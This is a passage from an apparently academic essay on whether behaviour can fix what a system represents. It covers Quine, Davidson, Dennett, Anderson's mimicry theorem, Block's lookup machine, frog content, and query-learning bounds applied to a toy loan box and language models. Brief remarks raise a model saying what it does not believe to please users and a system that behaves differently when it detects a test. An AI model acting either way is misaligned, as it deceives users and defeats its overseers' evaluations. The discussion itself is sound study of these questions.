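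Friedman and Duede (2026) raise a similar worry about language models in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. Researchers have trained probes on sentences labelled "true" or "false", and some have concluded that the models represent truth. But the labels would be much the same if they marked whether experts widely believed each sentence. Distinguishing the two would require sentences about which the experts were wrong.

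### Quine and the rabbit

The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that no input can separate some rival interpretations. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", and finds that speakers assent to "Gavagai?" when a rabbit is in view and dissent when none is. The linguist can rule out "food" by showing them some other food. But "undetached rabbit part" and "rabbit stage" (a brief slice of a rabbit's life) fit every answer as well as "rabbit" does, because any possible situation that contains one of the three also contains the other two.

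To ask the speaker what "gavagai" refers to, the linguist must already have translated the local words for "is the same as". Suppose they point to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A yes would rule out rabbit parts, since an ear is not a foot, but only if the linguist has translated those words correctly. If the words mean "belongs to the same rabbit as", the rabbit-part translation also predicts a yes. An encyclopedia entry, *Quine Willard van Orman 1908*, gives the matching interpretation for rabbit stages, in which the speaker is answering whether two stages belong to the same series. *Gavagai again* (Williams 2008) describes Quine as claiming that the choice between these schemes makes no significant difference to which sentences come out true.

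Quine concluded that no fact makes one of these translations correct and the others wrong, which he called the indeterminacy of translation. This is a stronger claim than that we lack evidence. If nobody has submitted application 110 to the loan box, there is still a fact about what the box would do with it, and submitting it would reveal that fact. In physics, a realist can say that one of two theories is true even if no observation could ever distinguish them. Quine held that translation is different because several translations fit all the physical facts about the speakers, including what they would say in any circumstances, and there is no further fact to make one of them correct.

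The argument that there is no fact about which interpretation of a word is right, because behaviour doesn't settle it, depends on the premise that meaning has no source beyond people's dispositions to speak and act. Quine accepted this premise because people learn a language from what others observably say and do. A critic who thinks that meaning also depends on the structure of the brain, or on the causal history of a word, can accept everything in the rabbit example and still reject the conclusion.

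### Davidson's principle of charity

Donald Davidson, who developed Quine's ideas, wanted to work out a speaker's beliefs and the meanings of their words together. *The Principle of Charity (Davidson)*, in the You On AI Field Guide, explains that this is difficult because an interpreter needs to know each to find the other. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, in which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is largely rational and largely right about the world, and looks for meanings that fit this assumption.

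Dennett's box B shows how the principle of charity can decide between interpretations that predict the same behaviour. Suppose someone proposes that box B uses the red light to signal "false" and is wrong about nearly everything, so that it "believes" that whales fly and that New York is the capital of Spain. This proposal predicts the same flashes as Al and Bo's account for every string, so no experiment on the lights could tell the two apart. The principle of charity rules out the proposal because it would leave a well-informed system with almost no true beliefs.

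Charity can also go too far, since people make systematic mistakes. *Rationality and Charity* (1983) argues that the stronger versions of the principle would obstruct the study of human behaviour, because psychologists and economists may have good reasons to interpret people as irrational. *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality* (Henderson, 1987) treats charity as a rule for producing a first draft of a translation, which allows for later evidence of irrationality.

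Language models raise the same problem because they can give an impressive answer and then an apparently irrational one. In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) recommend the pragmatic methods that social scientists developed for understanding strange behaviour in other cultures. They argue that these methods help us see when to regard a model's behaviour as irrational and explain it in non-rational terms.

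### Real patterns and lucky guesses

A prediction can succeed by accident. Sixteen rules fit the loan box's past records, and at most one of them will predict correctly for every new applicant. Anyone who ties content to predictive success has to explain how attributing beliefs differs from finding a lucky fit.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses printed frames of 900 black and white dots to explain what makes a pattern real. A bit map, which lists every dot in turn, takes 900 bits. If each of the frame's ten rows alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, one short sentence can describe the whole frame. If stray dots spoil the pattern, the description must also list them. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

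The saving shrinks as the noise grows. If noise reverses each dot independently with probability p, the best code for the exceptions needs on average about 900 × H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This comes to about 73 bits when noise reverses 1% of the dots, 730 bits at 25%, and the full 900 at 50%, where no pattern remains.

Dennett then turns to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, a configuration of some ten trillion cells could work as a computer and play chess. An observer could predict its future perfectly by applying the rule to every cell. An observer who recognised the chess player could look for good moves instead, making riskier predictions with a tiny fraction of the computation. Every cell is visible, so the observer who talks about chess is not guessing at hidden machinery.

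Compression alone does not rule out luck, because a small set of data may have a short description by chance. Predicting new cases is a better safeguard, and Dennett relies on it when he compares everyday psychology with astrology. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns in events, but he remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them to others. Attributions of belief also predict the effects of interventions. A sign reading "Free Lunch" should draw a bigger crowd to a restaurant in New York than to one in Tokyo, because more passers-by in New York will come to believe that lunch is free, while changing the colour of the lettering should matter less.

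### How far content depends on the interpreter

Critics also complain that the view makes content depend on the interpreter. Dennett's definition answers part of this, because a real pattern exists even if nobody notices it. But the same behaviour may contain several real patterns, and an interpreter then has to choose among them.

Davidson thought the choice between rival interpretations was harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this analogy is flawed because two good interpretations can lead to different predictions. In his example, Brown and Jones both predict Ella's behaviour from the beliefs and desires they attribute to her. They agree about most things, but each is sometimes right where the other is wrong.

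The loan box can reproduce the situation. Suppose its rule is "A and (B or C)" and all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. An observer who uses "A and B" is wrong only about 101, and one who uses "A and C" is wrong only about 110. Each is right about seven of the eight kinds, and each is right in one of their two disagreements. This tie won't last, because either observer can study their mistakes and improve their rule. Dennett claims that with people, the mistakes may have no pattern that would allow this. Brown and Jones could then do better only by giving up talk of beliefs and desires and tracing the physical details, which would take enormous effort.

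Brown and Jones may disagree about something serious, such as whether Ella will take her own life. If Brown correctly predicts that she will, Jones can still count his own failed prediction as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett holds that no deeper fact need make either account the true description of her beliefs, and he accepts that the choice between them would be up to the observer.

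This stretches what it means to predict equally well. "Rabbit" and "rabbit stage" predict the same answer every time, whereas Brown and Jones have similar overall records but make different mistakes. The claim that there is no further fact is much easier to accept about rabbit stages than about whether Ella was suicidal. Dennett does, however, count an interpretation as refuted if someone can save it only by inventing more and more peculiar beliefs, such as that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil. That judgement relies partly on a preference for simpler accounts, which needs its own defence.

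The philosopher Jerry Fodor would have looked for the deciding fact in the brain. He held that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also exists as a pattern of structures in the brain, in an internal language of thought. Dennett replied that an orderly pattern can emerge from many small processes, none of which has that order itself. If he is right about human brains, examining Ella's might reveal nothing that neatly matches Brown's account or Jones's.

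### Interpreting language models

For an interpretationist, whether a language model has beliefs depends on whether attributing them best explains what it does. Goldstein and Levinstein find the strongest evidence of such beliefs in coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. Such an agent divides a large task into smaller ones, writes code, tests it and revises its plan when something fails. A natural explanation is that the agent has beliefs about the state of the code and wants to meet the user's specification.

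They also give reasons for doubt. The agent's goals come from the user's instructions, and an agent that starts every session afresh has no lasting set of beliefs. Their main worry is that a small change in a question's wording can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or the model may have a single stable goal across all conversations, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it does not believe. They leave the question open and call for tests of how a model's strategies in games change with the prompt. Such tests could help decide between the replies, because a model that mainly wants to please should change its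 answers to match what each user seems to want to hear, even when the task stays the same.

Friedman and Duede also argue for testing behaviour in many settings, because a single setting cannot distinguish similar attitudes. Their example is the difference between believing a claim and merely accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. Acceptance varies with the practical stakes, while belief responds to evidence and should stay the same when only the stakes change. So an experimenter can keep the evidence fixed, raise the stakes, and see whether the system still relies on the claim.

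In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) set researchers a more ambitious goal, "thought logging", which means building a system that records an AI's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. A very simple log might show the goal of winning a chess game, then 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, uses Quine's argument against this proposal. It argues that, on an interpretivist theory, several incompatible logs might fit an agent equally well, so the log would depend partly on choices the interpreter made beforehand. It concludes that researchers must either give up interpretivism or justify much stricter constraints on interpretation.

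In Chalmers's project, the interpreter knows the network's structure, weights and internal activity, and relevant facts about its environment, as well as its behaviour. He notes that theories based on how a system uses its states often leave content indeterminate, and that philosophers increasingly combine them with theories based on the information the states carry. The extra facts about the network and its environment would exclude some logs, although Quine thought indeterminacy would remain even if we knew all the physical facts.

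The harm would depend on how the remaining logs differed. An engineer could use any of them if they differed only as Fahrenheit and Celsius do. But if they differed like Brown's and Jones's accounts of Ella, two logs that had predicted equally well could differ on whether an agent was about to do something dangerous.

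## The view that a fact remains which behaviour cannot show

Realists about representation hold that if two thought logs contradict each other, at most one is true, however well both predict behaviour. They think that what a system represents depends on its inner workings, surroundings or past, which can differ between systems that give the same output for every input. A realist has to show that behaviour is consistent with several hypotheses and that something other than behaviour makes one of them true. Defenders of the predictive view can often accept the first claim and deny the second.

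### Pictures or sentences in the head

In the 1970s, psychologists argued about what the mind stores when someone pictures a scene. Roger Shepard, Stephen Kosslyn and others thought mental images have some of the spatial properties of real pictures. Zenon Pylyshyn and others thought they are more like descriptions, made of abstract statements (propositions) about objects and their arrangement. By then hardly anyone doubted that people experience mental images, so the dispute was about the format behind the experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* calls the dispute "notoriously irreconcilable".

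Much of the evidence came from response times. When people judge whether two drawings show the same object at different angles, they take longer when the difference in angle is larger, as if they were turning a picture in their heads. They also take longer to shift their attention between two points on an imagined map if the points are further apart.

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that neither side could win with evidence of this kind, although he had earlier defended the propositional side. A representation does nothing until some process acts on it, so any prediction depends on both. Kosslyn and a colleague had objected that if mental images were descriptions, they should be especially easy to turn through 180°, since the mind could swap left with right and top with bottom, yet people take longer over 180° than over 45°.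 Anderson replied that nothing about a picture makes turning it gradual either, since a computer can turn a stored picture through 180° with no more work than through 1°. Both theories need the added assumption that the mind turns things a little at a time.

Anderson defended mental pictures in the same way. Pylyshyn had pointed out that when people forget part of a scene, they forget something meaningful, such as a lamp, rather than an arbitrary strip of the picture. Anderson answered that the mind might store a scene as several small pictures linked by verbal labels, so that forgetting the picture of the lamp would mean forgetting the whole lamp.

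### Anderson's mimicry theorem

Anderson then proved a general result. He divided any theory of how a mind gets from stimulus to response into three processes. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus S into an internal state I. Transformation, T, turns one internal state into another. Decoding, D, turns an internal state into a response R. In the simplest case,

E(S) = I, T(I) = I′, D(I′) = R.

A rival theory has different internal states and its own encoding, E*. The theorem applies if a function f pairs each state in the original theory with a distinct state in the rival. Both f and its inverse, f⁻¹, must be computable, and E*(S) must equal f(E(S)) for every stimulus S. Anderson called this condition the preservation of internal distinctions. If two stimuli have different states in the original theory, they must also have different states in the rival.

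The rival can then copy the original by using the processes

T* = f T f⁻¹ and D* = D f⁻¹,

where the rightmost step comes first. Starting from the state f(I), T* translates it back to I, applies T, and translates the result forward to f(T(I)). D* translates a state back and gives the response that D would have given. The two theories therefore predict the same response to every stimulus, and their internal steps correspond one to one. To match the response times as well, the rival has to translate, transform and translate again in the time that the original takes for T alone. Anderson allowed himself to assume that it could, because nobody knew enough about the brain to set a speed limit.

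Suppose two loan boxes both follow the rule "A and B". One stores 1 for yes and 0 for no, combines the digits for income and home with an "and" component, and approves if the result is 1. The other, reversed box stores 0 for yes and 1 for no, so f swaps the two digits. By Anderson's recipe, the reversed box would swap the stored digits back, apply "and", and swap the result again. But those steps are equivalent to a single "or", because the result is 1, meaning refusal, whenever the applicant lacks an income or lacks a home. An engineer could therefore build the reversed box with one "or" component and no translation.

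Anderson's own example was an experiment in which people saw a tilted letter and had to say whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. In his picture-based model, the mind stores the letter as a grid of 1s and 0s, turns the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored letter. In the propositional model, the mind stores a list of the letter's lines, their lengths and angles, and the letter's tilt. The general recipe would turn the list into a grid, rotate it slightly and turn it back into a list. Only the tilt would change, so the propositional model can adjust the tilt directly by a small amount at each step. Both models predict the same answers and the same increase in response time as the letter tilts further.

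Anderson concluded that psychologists would not be able to tell whether an internal representation is pictorial or propositional, "barring decisive physiological data". If researchers could open the brain and watch it operate on pictures or on propositions, he thought, that would settle the matter, but he considered such a discovery unlikely. The main physiological evidence at the time was that the brain's right hemisphere is better at spatial tasks and the left at verbal ones. That could mean that the right hemisphere stores pictures. It could also mean that the right hemisphere holds the procedures for spatial tasks, which work on propositions like everything else. (Researchers can open up an artificial network much more easily, though they still have to interpret what they find.)

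The theorem supports only part of the realist's case. Some people told Anderson that the difference between two such closely matched theories seemed almost meaningless, and he agreed. He wanted psychologists to build a model that fits the evidence and stop trying to show that no other model could. Experiments would still matter, because evidence that refutes a model also refutes every model equivalent to it.

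The theorem is also about format, and two systems can represent the same things in different formats. Since f pairs the states one to one, a theorist can say that each state represents whatever its partner represents. The two loan boxes keep track of income and home ownership, but in opposite codes. So the theorem gives us much more reason to doubt that behaviour can reveal how a system represents things than to doubt that it can reveal what the system represents.

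### Replies to Anderson

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, answered that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions, and listed five claims in the argument that he considered fallacies:

- Behavioural data cannot distinguish rival models.
- An invertible function connects the corresponding states of rival theories.
- Propositional models deserve as much credence as image models because they can account for the same data.
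- Propositional descriptions are parsimonious models.
- Image models are no use for research unless someone has defined them in explicitly measurable terms.

The criticism of the invertible function seems the most damaging. Suppose that on one theory the mind stores the exact distance between a lamp and a chair, while on another it stores only that the lamp is beside the chair. Many pictures then correspond to one description, so no function can pair them one to one. The theories also predict different mistakes, since only someone who had stored the exact distance could reliably notice that the lamp had moved slightly. Anderson's condition excludes such pairs of theories. He could always write a fuller description that met the condition, but theories of memory often differ over what the mind leaves out.

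The criticism about credence raises a different problem, because a theorist can adjust a model to match results that a rival predicted in advance. Anderson anticipated this and accepted that a successful prediction supports the combination of representation and process that produced it, but he denied that it supports the representation on its own.

Pylyshyn agreed with the younger Anderson that mental images are more like descriptions, but he thought evidence could settle the question. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, calls two theories weakly equivalent if the mechanisms they describe give the same outputs for the same inputs. Strong equivalence also requires the mechanisms to produce those outputs in the same way. He imagines two theories that predict a person's response times equally well. In one, the theorist calculates each time from an equation. The other explains each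 time by the number of operations the process has to perform. Pylyshyn thinks any psychologist would prefer the second theory.

He also distinguishes what makes a claim true from how anyone could test it. A definite claim about what happens inside someone's head is true or false even if nobody has yet invented a suitable experiment. This completes the realist's case, at least for claims about internal steps. A defender of the predictive view can accept all of this and still deny that those steps determine what the person believes or represents.

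According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Pylyshyn thought the main evidence about hidden steps was "relative complexity evidence", meaning evidence about how demanding one task is compared with another. Response times are the usual measure. But Anderson's theorem covers response times too, so they can favour one theory only if we have independent reason to think certain operations take longer than others.

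Response times can be hard to interpret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which people scanned a map they had learned and were now imagining. They took longer to scan a distance marked as 80 miles than one marked as 20 miles, even though the two were equally long on the map. If they were only moving their attention across an inner picture, the labels should have made no difference. Pylyshyn argues that people know it takes longer to look across a greater distance, and that when asked to scan an image, they behave as they would if they were really looking. In that case, the response times reflect what people know about seeing and are poor evidence about the format of the image.

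Anderson thought that efficiency might provide some evidence beyond behaviour. In one experiment, people recognised polygons with 24 corners as quickly as polygons with 6, whereas other work suggested that matching verbal material takes longer as it becomes more complex. A theory with one format for everything could reproduce this difference only if the mind held back some of its capacity when dealing with words, which would be wasteful. He had doubts about the polygon experiment, because the wrong answers for complicated shapes also had more corners out of place, so people could reject them after remembering a smaller share of the corners. He also noted that the programming language INTERLISP has separate formats for lists, grids and strings of text, because a program that keeps everything in lists runs much more slowly. Efficiency therefore suggested to him that the mind has three formats,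 although parsimony seemed to favour one. He thought neither efficiency nor parsimony could reveal what the formats are, because a format is efficient only in combination with particular processes.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most observers eventually decided that Anderson's equivalence was not especially interesting or important. They could treat it as a case of Duhem's problem about auxiliary assumptions, and psychologists can often test those assumptions separately.

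### A machine with stored answers

Anderson's rival theories both involve a good deal of internal processing. The philosopher Ned Block looked for a case in which a system behaves exactly like an intelligent one but does almost no internal processing. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he argued against a refined version of the Turing test. In the original test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. On the refined version, a system is intelligent, at least in conversation, if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type.

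Block's machine stores conversations that someone could type in an hour. There are finitely many of these, because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. An enormous team of programmers goes through them all and records each one in which one party's remarks make sense throughout. To keep the replies consistent, the team might always write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recordings that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the recordings that begin with those three sentences, and so on for an hour.

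This machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand. Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and secretly passes each one's moves to the other. His play looks brilliant until we find out how he does it. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a position he calls psychologism.

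Under psychologism, a creature can be intelligent without thinking as we do. Block imagines Martians who behave just like us but process information very differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinist to call them unintelligent for that reason. He claims only that some ways of producing behaviour, such as looking up every answer, are not intelligent.

The argument about intelligence also applies to representation. Suppose the judge describes a game of chess move by move and asks what White should do. A human expert would keep track of where the pieces are. Block's machine would give equally good advice, but it would only keep track of its place among the recordings, and nothing in it would have to represent where the white queen is.

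### The size of the table

The most obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block quotes an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

Block points out that the programmers could save space by arranging the conversations as a tree, with a single stored reply to each remark the judge might make. By his figures, fifty remarks from the judge would still lead to 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ particles, so a machine that stored one branch on each particle would run out of particles at the judge's sixth remark.

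In the blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber reports that a machine relying on memorised answers could pass a test lasting no more than a few seconds. He derived this limit from the laws of physics alone, using how much information a region of space can hold and how fast signals can cross it. So a judge who has had a long and varied conversation with a machine can be sure, without opening it, that it does not contain a complete table of answers.

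Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and an imaginary counterexample can refute a definition even if the laws of physics rule it out. Both sides can be right, because behaviour may fail to define intelligence and still be very good evidence of it. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, tries to reconcile philosophers' usual view that passing the test is not sufficient for intelligence with the strong impression that a machine which passed it would make on us.

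Someone could instead build the size limit into the definition of intelligence, making it the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponentially growing search. Block welcomes this proposal because anyone who adds a condition on what happens inside the machine has accepted his main point. He offers another counterexample, a computer that tracks every particle in your body, calculates how they would move as you read a question, and works out which keys your fingers would press. It needs no table of conversations and can carry on for years by solving the same equations repeatedly. Block thinks this machine is not intelligent either, but the case is much less clear, since many people would say that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a thinker does think.

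Other critics question whether the table is as stupid as Block assumes. McDermott (2013), in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test*, rules out a table that sentient beings produced by acting out all the possible responses. The table might instead come from a program that automatically "optimised" a working computer model of a mind by replacing its calculations with stored results. He argues that anyone who would have credited the original model with mental states should credit the optimised version with them too. *Behaviorism and psychologism* contains a different objection, that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows its lack of intelligence.

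The argument from size doesn't work for small systems. A complete table for the loan box needs only eight rows, and the box's decisions could not show whether it combines income with home ownership or looks up the applicant's row. Each extra yes/no question on the form doubles the table, so a form with 300 questions would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows. Even then, size rules out only a complete table. Block suggests that a machine with a modest store of conversations and some tricks might do as well on a long test as most people, who often get bored or stop listening.

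### What the frog's brain represents

The remaining argument uses a real animal, the frog, which snaps at small dark moving things. In its pond, most of these are flies. Experimenters can easily separate these features from being food. A frog will snap at a lead pellet flicked past it, and it will starve among dead flies because they don't move. So the frog uses size, darkness and movement. The philosophers in this debate accept that, but they disagree about what the brain state that triggers the snap represents. If it represents food, the frog is mistaken about the pellet, but if it represents a small dark moving thing, the frog is right about the pellet and is only unlucky that it isn't food.

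The simplest causal theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. Both flies and pellets cause the frog's state, so on this theory it represents "fly or pellet", and the frog is right both times. Anything else that triggered the state would also become part of what it represents, so the state could never be wrong. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Similarly, if a smudge on the form sometimes switches on the loan box's wire for home ownership, the wire would represent "home-owner or smudge" and could never be in error. A theory of content has to explain why some causes determine what a state represents while others only produce mistakes.

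Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that a state gets its content during a period of learning. For example, a child may learn to apply a word to robins while a teacher corrects errors. If a finch triggers the same state after the lessons end, the child has made a mistake, because the lessons had already fixed the content. Fodor objected that a finch would have triggered the state during the lessons too if one had flown past, so even then the state was a sign only of "robin or finch". Dretske later argued that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that it can acquire this function when learning gives it control over behaviour because of what it indicates. This doesn't help much with the frog, whose response is largely inborn. Dretske himself doubted that we have a principled reason to say that a simple creature with only one fixed way of detecting a distant object represents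 that object and not some nearer sign of it.

Fodor proposed that a thought represents the thing whose causal link to it does not depend on the other links. Suppose that horses cause thoughts of horses, and that cows on a dark night sometimes do too. Cows do so only because they look like horses, which already cause such thoughts. If horses stopped causing the thought, cows would stop too, but horses could still cause it if cows did not. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. In the frog's case, flies trigger the state only because they are small, dark and moving. Large, pale flies would not trigger it, while pellets still would. Fodor concluded that the state represents small dark moving things.

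Ruth Millikan looks instead at the mechanisms in the frog that use the state to snap, swallow and digest. These mechanisms survived because they fed the frog's ancestors, which they could do only when those ancestors caught food. Millikan therefore concludes that the state represents frog food and that snapping at a pellet is a mistake, even if every frog would make it.

Karen Neander also appeals to evolutionary history but concentrates on the part of the brain that produces the state. Evolution favoured a detector that responded to certain visible features, so for Neander the state represents something small, dark and moving. The frog is therefore not mistaken about the pellet, but her account still allows for mistakes. After damage to a nearby part of the brain, toads snap at almost anything that moves, including large objects they would normally avoid. Neander can say that such a toad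 misrepresents a large object as small, because its detector no longer responds as it evolved to.

| Theory | What the frog's state represents | Is snapping at a pellet a mistake? | Evidence beyond current behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple causal theory | Whatever triggers it | No | The causes of the internal state |
| Dretske's learned functions | No clear answer for an inborn response | Unclear | Learning history |
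| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | Small dark moving thing | No | Which causal links would survive if others broke |
| Millikan's function theory | Frog food | Yes | How use of the state helped the frog's ancestors survive |
| Neander's function theory | Small dark moving thing | No | Which features the detector evolved to respond to |

Fodor argued that evolutionary history can't decide between these descriptions. In the ancestral pond, a frog that caught small dark moving things also caught flies, and natural selection depends on how much a frog eats, however we describe what it catches. The philosopher Elliott Sober had already described a toy that helps answer this. It sorts balls by letting them fall through holes of decreasing size, and since all the smallest balls happen to be green, only green balls reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size,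 because their size lets them through. In the same way, a biologist can say that the frog's ancestors survived because they caught food, not because they caught dark things.

This does not settle the disagreement between Millikan and Neander, because the features had their effects at different stages. Darkness and movement caused the detector to respond, and nutrition caused the frog to survive. Millikan and Neander could agree on every detail of this history and still disagree about which stage determines the content.

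History-based theories also have a strange consequence. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact copy of a person. Suppose it copied a frog instead. The copy would snap at the same things as the original, and its brain would match cell for cell. On Millikan's and Neander's theories, its brain states would represent nothing at first, because they have no evolutionary history and so no functions. On Fodor's theory, they would represent small dark moving things straight away. No test of the two frogs, even with a complete map of both brains, could settle whether the copy's states represent anything. Many philosophers find it hard to believe that they represent nothing. Millikan accepts this result, just as someone might accept that an accidental copy of a banknote is not real money.

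Dennett drew the opposite conclusion from such cases. He imagined scientists moving some frogs to a zoo with no flies, where the keepers feed them by launching food pellets past them. At first we might say that the frogs mistake the pellets for flies. After many generations in which frogs that are better at catching pellets leave more descendants, it seems more natural to say that the frogs' brains detect pellets. Dennett thought that no fact settles exactly when the content changed, and that there was no precise fact about what it was before the change either.

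A realist can reply that gradual changes often lack an exact boundary. Nobody can name the generation in which one species became another, but there are still clear cases of each. The frog in its original pond is harder for the realist because nothing there is changing, and the theories still give conflicting accounts of it.

The philosopher Frances Egan's *How to think about mental content* offers a way to accept more than one answer. It distinguishes the mathematical content of a computational theory, which concerns the function a mechanism computes, from its cognitive content, which relates the mechanism to things in the creature's surroundings. Egan thinks researchers choose the cognitive content partly to suit what they want to explain. Someone who studies how frogs survive in ponds can then say that the state represents food, while someone who studies how the detector works can say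 that it represents a small dark moving thing. They need not disagree, but they have given up the realist's claim that only one description is correct.

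## How many tests are enough

On the experimenter's view, well-chosen inputs can reveal which features a system uses. The number of inputs needed depends mostly on what the experimenter can assume about the system. In the simplest case, the system takes n yes/no features and gives a yes/no answer determined entirely by the current input.

An experimenter who can try every input can identify all the relevant features, because a complete table of the box's answers contains every pair of inputs that differ in only one feature. Those pairs determine relevance under the definition we used for the loan box, which Bshouty and Costa (2017) also use in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*. But the table has 2ⁿ rows for a form with n yes-or-no questions, which is about a billion for 30 questions.

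Each yes/no answer splits the remaining hypotheses into two groups, and in the worst case the larger group is left. Separating k hypotheses therefore takes at least log₂ k answers. Separating the sixteen functions that fit the loan box's past records takes at least four, so no strategy can use fewer tests than trying the four untested inputs.

An observer who assumes nothing about the rule has to try every input. With n features there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible rules, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 2ⁿ, the number of possible inputs. To use fewer tests, the observer has to assume something that excludes some of the rules.

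### Finding relevant features by halving

Suppose a box approves or refuses applicants based on eight yes/no features. It approves an applicant with all eight, 11111111, and refuses one with none, 00000000, so at least one feature must matter. We could find one by turning the features on one at a time until the answer changed, which might take seven queries, but a binary search needs only three. The table shows the search when the box's rule, which the observer doesn't know, is "feature 3 and feature 6".

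| Query | Answer | Pair of inputs with different answers | Features in which the pair differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 00000000 and 11111111 | 1 to 8 |
| 11110000 | Refuse | 11110000 and 11111111 | 5 to 8 |
| 11111100 | Approve | 11110000 and 11111100 | 5 and 6 |
| 11111000 | Refuse | 11111000 and 11111100 | 6 |

Given two inputs that got different answers, an observer can find a feature that affects the answer by testing an input halfway between them. The new answer must differ from one of the first two, so the observer keeps that pair and has half as many features left to consider. *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (2019) shows that repeating this step takes at most log₂ n queries, rounded up, for n features. A thousand features need at most ten queries and a million need at most twenty, however complicated the rule is.

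The search found feature 6 but not feature 3. To find another relevant feature, the observer needs two inputs that agree on feature 6 but get different answers. Here 00000100 and 11111111 are such a pair, and three more queries on inputs between them identify feature 3. The hard part is finding such pairs, or being sure that none remain.

Bshouty and Costa study the case where at most d of the n features matter. Suppose that at most three out of a thousand do, and that the box has refused everyone so far. If no applicant has had features 12, 40 and 700 together, the observer can't tell a box that refuses everyone from one that approves only people with all three. The same is true of any other three features and any other combination of their values, so the observer must submit applicants who cover all eight combinations for every choice of three features. Bshouty and Costa report that this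 takes on the order of 2ᵈ log n queries.

One applicant can cover a combination of values for many groups of three features at once, so the number of applicants needed is manageable. Bshouty and Costa prove a bound by which 192 randomly generated applicants have at least a 99% chance of covering every combination of values for every three features out of a thousand. The answers for these applicants also supply the pairs for the binary searches. If a relevant feature is still undiscovered, at least two of the 192 applicants agree on all the features found so far but got different answers. At most three searches are needed, each taking ten queries, so 222 queries are enough to determine the whole rule. Bshouty and Costa credit this kind of procedure to Damaschke.

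This all assumes that no more than three features matter. If a fourth does, the 222 answers may still fit a rule with three, and the observer couldn't tell from them that the rule is wrong. Allowing for more relevant features also takes many more tests, because each one at least doubles the number of combinations to cover, and twenty features have more than a million combinations.

### One exceptional input

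Suppose the box refuses everyone except applicants with one combination of 30 features. All 30 features are relevant, because changing any one of them would turn that applicant's approval into a refusal. But until the observer finds that combination, every answer is a refusal, so the observer has no approved applicant to compare with a refused one when searching for the relevant features.

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, showed that finding a single exceptional input can require testing almost every possible input. She imagined an adversary who has not yet chosen the exceptional input and answers no to each query as long as another candidate remains. Each answer rules out only one candidate. With 30 binary features there are 2³⁰ candidates, so the observer may need 1,073,741,823 queries, even though the base-2 logarithm of the number of hypotheses is only 30. At a thousand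 queries a second, the search would take about twelve days. With 60 features, it would take more than 36 million years.

An observer might settle for a rule that is nearly always right. Angluin describes such a standard, proposed by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, which requires a hypothesis that will probably make few mistakes on inputs drawn at random from some population. If a hypothesis is wrong about more than 1% of applicants, its chance of predicting all q random decisions correctly is less than 0.99^q. For 459 decisions, the chance is less than 1%. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of features.

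This guarantee is useful for predicting decisions, but it doesn't show which features the box uses. If all combinations of the 30 features were equally common, "Refuse everyone" would almost certainly pass the 459 tests and be right about all but one in a billion applicants. Yet that hypothesis implies that no feature matters, when all 30 do. The guarantee also applies only to the population that the tests came from. If the observer drew the applicants from the loan box's past records, "A and B" and "A and C" would both pass any number of tests.

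Whether a rare exception matters depends on what the system does in that case. The exception may be a harmless quirk, or someone may have built it in deliberately, as with a system that behaves differently when it detects a test.

### When the output is a product of powers

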